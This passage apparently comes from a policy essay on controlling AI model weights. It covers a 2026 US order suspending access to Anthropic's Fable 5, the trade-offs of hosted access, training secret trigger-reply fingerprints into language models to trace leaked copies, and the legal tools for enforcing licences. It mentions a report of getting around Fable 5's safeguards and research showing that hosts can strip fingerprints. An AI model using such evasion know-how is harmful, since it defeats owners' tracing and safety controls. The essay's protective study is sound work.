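| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Public | Trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of approved organisations | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the requirement | Public again from 1 July | Restored, with Anthropic still seeking to add partners |

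Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed the Amazon report about getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, switching off Fable 5 did little to restrict access to that particular ability.

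The restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

This withdrawal worked far better than anything Microsoft could do about a leaked Windows XP key, because users had no copies that could keep running. But the order was aimed at foreigners, and Anthropic had to cut off Americans too. Its servers could recognise an account instantly, but it had no reliable way to verify the owner's nationality in real time.

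The order was also legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the customer didn't receive the software's underlying technology or source code. Companies had relied on the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department didn't already have that power.

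### Privacy, dependence and concentrated power

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and admits that this policy has hurt its standing with customers. Running a hosted model inside a TEE can keep requests secret from the developer, but then the developer has to rely on automatic checks.

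Customers also depend on the developer, which, as Cheng and colleagues point out, can filter requests, alter answers or replace the model without asking them. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening in June and waited 19 days to get it back. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which helped customers that could switch. One customer with employees in Canada sued the government. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. A company with a local copy would have been unaffected, because nobody could have withdrawn that copy.

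The broadest objection to hosted access is that it gives a few companies power over who may use an important technology. Shevlane replies that developers don't have to make these decisions alone. Governments could set rules about who gets which abilities, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Independent bodies could set the standards instead.

He also doubts that publishing the weights would spread power. Drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he distinguishes the freedom to use a technology from power over how other people use it. Publication gives everyone that freedom without giving anyone a say in what others do, and it makes collective rules harder to enforce. The benefits would also be unequal. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mostly help the police, who are allowed to use them, and an employee can't turn AI surveillance software on their boss. Hosted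 access could even restrain the powerful, for instance if a developer refused to serve a government that wanted a model for political repression.

That is a good answer to the claim that open weights automatically make power more equal. His answer about governance depends on how governments behave, and the events of June are not encouraging. The Commerce Department took the decision away from Anthropic, but did so by a private letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. When the department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6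 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would be closer to what Shevlane had in mind. Without one, hosted access lets a government cut off a model's users everywhere by pressuring one company.

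## Tracing copies and enforcing licences in law

The US government could have Fable 5 switched off within hours because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. An order to the developer can't stop somebody who runs a copy on their own machine, but the developer can still try to find out who made the copy and take them to court.

### Traitor tracing

Pay-television companies have faced a similar problem because they send every subscriber the same encrypted signal, which a decoder then decrypts. If all decoders held the same key, a subscriber could publish it and the company would not know who had done so. In the 1990s cryptographers developed traitor tracing, which gives each subscriber a different key that can decrypt the same broadcast. When a key turns up in a pirate decoder, the company can look up whose it was and cut off only that key.

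The method fails if a subscriber shares the decrypted programme instead of the key. The programme contains no key and is the same for every subscriber, so it can't be traced to the person who shared it. Broadcasters can respond with watermarks, which are small differences between the pictures that each subscriber receives.

A model developer could also give each customer a personal key to an encrypted file, but a customer who wanted to stay anonymous would share the decrypted weights instead of the key. The loss would be greater than in television. A football match loses most of its value when it ends, so a pirate has to keep rebroadcasting new matches, whereas someone pirating a model needs only one copy of its weights.

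The developer therefore has to mark the weights themselves. It could alter the last digits of some weights in each customer's copy, but those changes might be lost if the customer stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. Most research has instead focused on marking the model's behaviour.

### Training a fingerprint into a model

A fingerprint is a secret prompt together with an unusual reply that the developer trains the model to give. Cheng and colleagues use fingerprints in OML 1.0, a version of their scheme that they consider ready to deploy. The developer writes n pairs of prompts qᵢ and replies rᵢ, then trains the model M further to minimise

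> λ₁T + λ₂ × (1/n) Σ ℓ(M(qᵢ), rᵢ) + λ₃R

T measures the model's errors on ordinary tasks, the sum measures how far its outputs for the secret prompts are from the chosen replies, and R is a penalty for losing what it had learned. The three λs set how much each part counts.

Random strings make convenient prompts because learning them hardly affects the model's other answers, but a company running the model could easily spot and block them. Prompts in ordinary language are harder to spot, but learning them does more damage to the model's general performance. The team fitted up to 1,024 natural-language fingerprints into Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and kept its performance high by repeatedly averaging the weights with the original ones during training.

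Companies often put standing instructions in front of the user's message, and these can disrupt a fingerprint. In tests with ten such instructions, the basic Mistral model gave the right reply only 61.9% of the time. Including other examples of standing instructions in the training raised this to 98.7%, but the model's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.46. The version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions improved from 47.1% to 98.1% with no drop in its score.

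The team also tested what happens when a customer trains the model further for its own purposes. They trained fingerprinted models for three passes over a public set of about 50,000 instructions.

| Fingerprints added | Still working afterwards | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

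Starting with eight times as many fingerprints as 1,024 left only 1.6 times as many survivors.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, several of whom also worked on OML, chose the replies more carefully. Their method ranks the possible next words by probability, excludes the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. This produces a sensible but uncommon reply, which the model can learn with little change to its weights. They added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, without making the model noticeably worse.

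Sensible replies have a drawback, which is that an innocent model may give one by chance. The original Llama model gave the chosen replies with an average probability of 1.4%. If it picked its words at random according to their probabilities, it would have about an even chance of matching at least one of 50 fingerprints. The developer should therefore wait for several matches. If it claims ownership only when more than m of M prompts get the marked reply, and it chose each reply from w candidates, the probability of a false claim is at most

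> exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/w)²)

With 50 prompts, three candidates and a threshold of 30 matches, this is less than one in a thousand.

### Catching a company that doesn't pay

OML 1.0 is meant for companies, called hosts, that run a licensed model as a public service. The host puts down a deposit, and the licence requires it to obtain a signed permission for every query. Testers pose as ordinary users and send secret prompts that make the licensed model give a marked reply. If a marked reply comes back and there is no record of a permission for that query, the host loses money from its deposit.

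Suppose the host leaves a share a of its queries unauthorised, and testers send n independent probes. The host escapes only if it happened to authorise every probe, so the chance of catching it is

> 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

A host that answers 10% of queries without authorisation (a = 0.1) has about a 99.5% chance of being caught by 50 probes. If only 70% of the fingerprints still work, as with the 1,024 above, the chance falls to about 97%. If the host cheats on only 1% of queries (a = 0.01), 50 probes would catch it less than 40% of the time, and the testers would need about 460 to reach 99%.

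The number of probes is limited because a host that learns it has failed a test also learns which prompt was secret and can block that prompt. Cheng and colleagues assume that each fingerprint works only once. The calculation also assumes that the host can't distinguish testers from customers.

If somebody runs a copy in private, as a criminal group might do with stolen weights on its own computers, there is no public service to send secret prompts to, so n is zero. The chance of detection is then also zero, whatever the value of a.

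### Identifying the customer who leaked

A developer can still use fingerprints to identify the source of a leak if it puts different ones in each customer's copy. When a leaked copy appears on a public website, the developer can download it and test it with each customer's prompts. If Meta had marked its copies of LLaMA this way, it might have learned whose copy reached 4chan, although not who was running the model afterwards.

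Customers who pool their copies could look for differences between them. Cheng and colleagues propose a defence that shares fingerprints among customers. Suppose at most three out of 1,000 customers are colluding. The developer divides the customers into four groups and creates four fingerprints, each of which goes into every copy except those of one group. Three people can belong to at most three groups, so at least one group is innocent, and every conspirator's copy contains the fingerprint missing from that group. When the conspirators' shared service gives the reply associated with that fingerprint, the developer can clear the whole group and divide the remaining customers again. Each round clears about a quarter of the suspects, so 20 rounds, or 80 probes, would reduce 1,000 customers to three or four.

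The developer has to mark the copies before delivering them, so it can't choose new groups after each result. The full scheme uses random groups and needs more fingerprints. The number of fingerprints rises slowly with the number of customers but steeply with the number of conspirators. The guarantee covers only two ways of combining the answers from the conspirators' models.

A fingerprint identifies which copy leaked but not who leaked it. An employee might have taken the file, or a hacker might have stolen it from a customer who followed every rule. When thieves used METR's API key, for example, METR was the victim.

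### How well fingerprints last

Many tests from 2025 and 2026 look encouraging. *FPEdit* (2025) describes a method that edits selected weights directly, and reports that on average 98.25% of the fingerprints survived when four models were retrained on three datasets. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most models kept their fingerprints after further training, and that the fingerprints also survived when the weights were stored at lower precision.

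In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to organise its conclusions according to a private set of templates whenever it answers questions on one subject, such as mathematics. The templates determine how the ideas relate to each other, while the wording varies. To test a suspected copy, the owner asks 100 ordinary questions, with no secret prompts, and counts the conclusions that fit the templates. An unmarked model should produce about three by chance. The owner claims the model only if more than 22 fit, which keeps the risk of a false claim below one in a thousand.

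The method recognised the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and test condition. It also worked on a model distilled from a marked one, even when only 5% of the training examples concerned the marked subject. That could help a developer show that a rival had trained on its model's answers, even if the weights had never left the developer's servers.

Inventors tend to report better results for their own methods than for other people's. In *KinGuard* (2026), further training completely erased the fingerprints of an older scheme, Chain & Hash, and made another scheme unreliable. KinGuard's own fingerprints survived almost perfectly when the researchers merged the fingerprinted model with another.

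A different approach compares the internal workings of two models, without training any mark into them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that some measures based directly on the weights weakened after extensive retraining, but a new measure still gave a near-perfect match for every retrained version of Llama-2-7B tested. This could show that one model descends from another, but not which customer leaked it, because unmarked copies are identical.

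Most of these tests check whether a mark survives changes that an honest customer might make. Marks are harder to protect against a dishonest host. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that such a host could completely evade ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful. Sun and colleagues published their method a year later and tested it against some deliberate attacks, but a developer would be unwise to rely on any current fingerprint against a skilled opponent.

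### Contracts, trade secrets and copyright

If a developer identifies the copier, its simplest claim is for breach of contract. American courts routinely enforce promises not to share confidential material. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't help against a stranger who downloads the leaked file.

Trade secret law can let a developer sue some people who never agreed to its licence. In the United States it protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers, or supplies under strict confidentiality terms, fit this definition well. The developer can sue whoever leaked them and anyone who obtained them knowing, or having good reason to know, that somebody had taken them improperly. But the protection ends once the information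 is generally known, so it weakens as a leaked file spreads. It doesn't cover weights that the developer published itself, because they aren't secret.

Copyright would be more useful after a leak, because it applies to everyone and doesn't depend on secrecy, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. American copyright protects original works by human authors, and an automatic calculation, not a person, sets the individual numbers in a weights file. But a developer can argue that its staff made creative choices about the data, design and training, and that weights are part of a computer program, which the law does protect. Copyright protects the program that loads the weights in any case, but someone with their own loading program can use the weights without it.

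### Bypassing a licence check

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools designed mainly for that purpose. Applying the Act to a licence check on weights raises two difficulties.

The measure has to protect a copyrighted work. If copyright doesn't cover weights, bypassing a check that guards only the weights doesn't break this law. The developer could reply that its check also guards the licensed program. That argument is reasonable against someone who alters the program, but weak against someone who loads the weights into llama.cpp instead.

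The measure also has to be effective. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court considered a printer that ran its software only after an electronic check of the toner cartridge. The court held that the check didn't control access to the software, since anyone who bought the printer could read the software from its memory. A licence check that leaves the weights file readable looks very similar. A developer would have a better case if it had encrypted the weights and kept the key inside a TEE.

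Trial courts have disagreed about whether using a genuine key without permission counts as circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court decided that using somebody else's valid password was not circumvention. In *Microsoft v. EEE Business* (2008), a California court decided that a company had circumvented Microsoft's protection by distributing a volume key without authorisation. A developer suing someone for using a leaked licence key could cite *Microsoft*, but the defendant would cite *I.M.S.*

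### Export controls

Export controls don't depend on who owns the copyright. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of some closed model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule exempted weights that developers had released to the public. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule in May 2025.

The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular company's exports with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to an analysis in the American law and national security publication Lawfare, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

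According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply. There is less doubt with a licence for local use, because the developer sends the customer the weights themselves.

Writers disagree about whether controls on weights can work. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks the government can still use export controls at the right chokepoints. Another Lawfare article, from July 2026, rejects the idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying its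 best models to rivals.

Sherman's point applies strongly to copied weights, which are easy to carry across a border, but less to hosted models, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

### Weights and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, so it doesn't prevent a private developer from refusing a customer or enforcing a contract. It could matter if the government decided who may publish or receive weights.

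The closest precedents come from disputes in the 1990s over the export of encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court ruled that the source code was speech and that the export licensing rules were unconstitutional, but it withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling stands.

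Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the encryption cases don't carry over to weights, because weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Programmers read and write source code, but nobody reads a list of 100 billion numbers in the same way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. An opposing article in Lawfare treats language models as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must have a compelling reason for it and a narrowly tailored way to pursue that reason.

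*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unresolved but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Courts have traditionally expected a government that licenses speech to decide quickly under clear standards and to allow prompt review by a judge. A private letter that takes effect at once and gives no specific reasons, like the one Anthropic received, would be hard to defend under those rules.

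### Whom the law can deter

Legal threats work best against an identifiable company with assets and customers. If it sells access to a copied model, testers can probe its service for evidence of copying, and a court can order it to pay damages. A large business that only uses the model internally is harder to catch, but an employee might report it, and few banks, for example, would risk a lawsuit to save a licence fee. The law therefore deters much the same kind of customer as Windows activation did.

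The law is harder to enforce against foreign companies, even when they have been identified. An American court might struggle to make the Chinese companies accused of distillation pay damages, for example. The US government can instead restrict what these companies buy. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling them controlled goods. This threat matters to a company that needs American chips, but much less to an intelligence agency that already has the computers it needs.

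An anonymous user with a private copy has little to fear from any of these laws. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes a similar objection to a US ban on open models, that it would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The article also opposes a ban, but it argues that developers should still have to reduce a model's risks. They can do that before release, when the government still knows whom to hold responsible.
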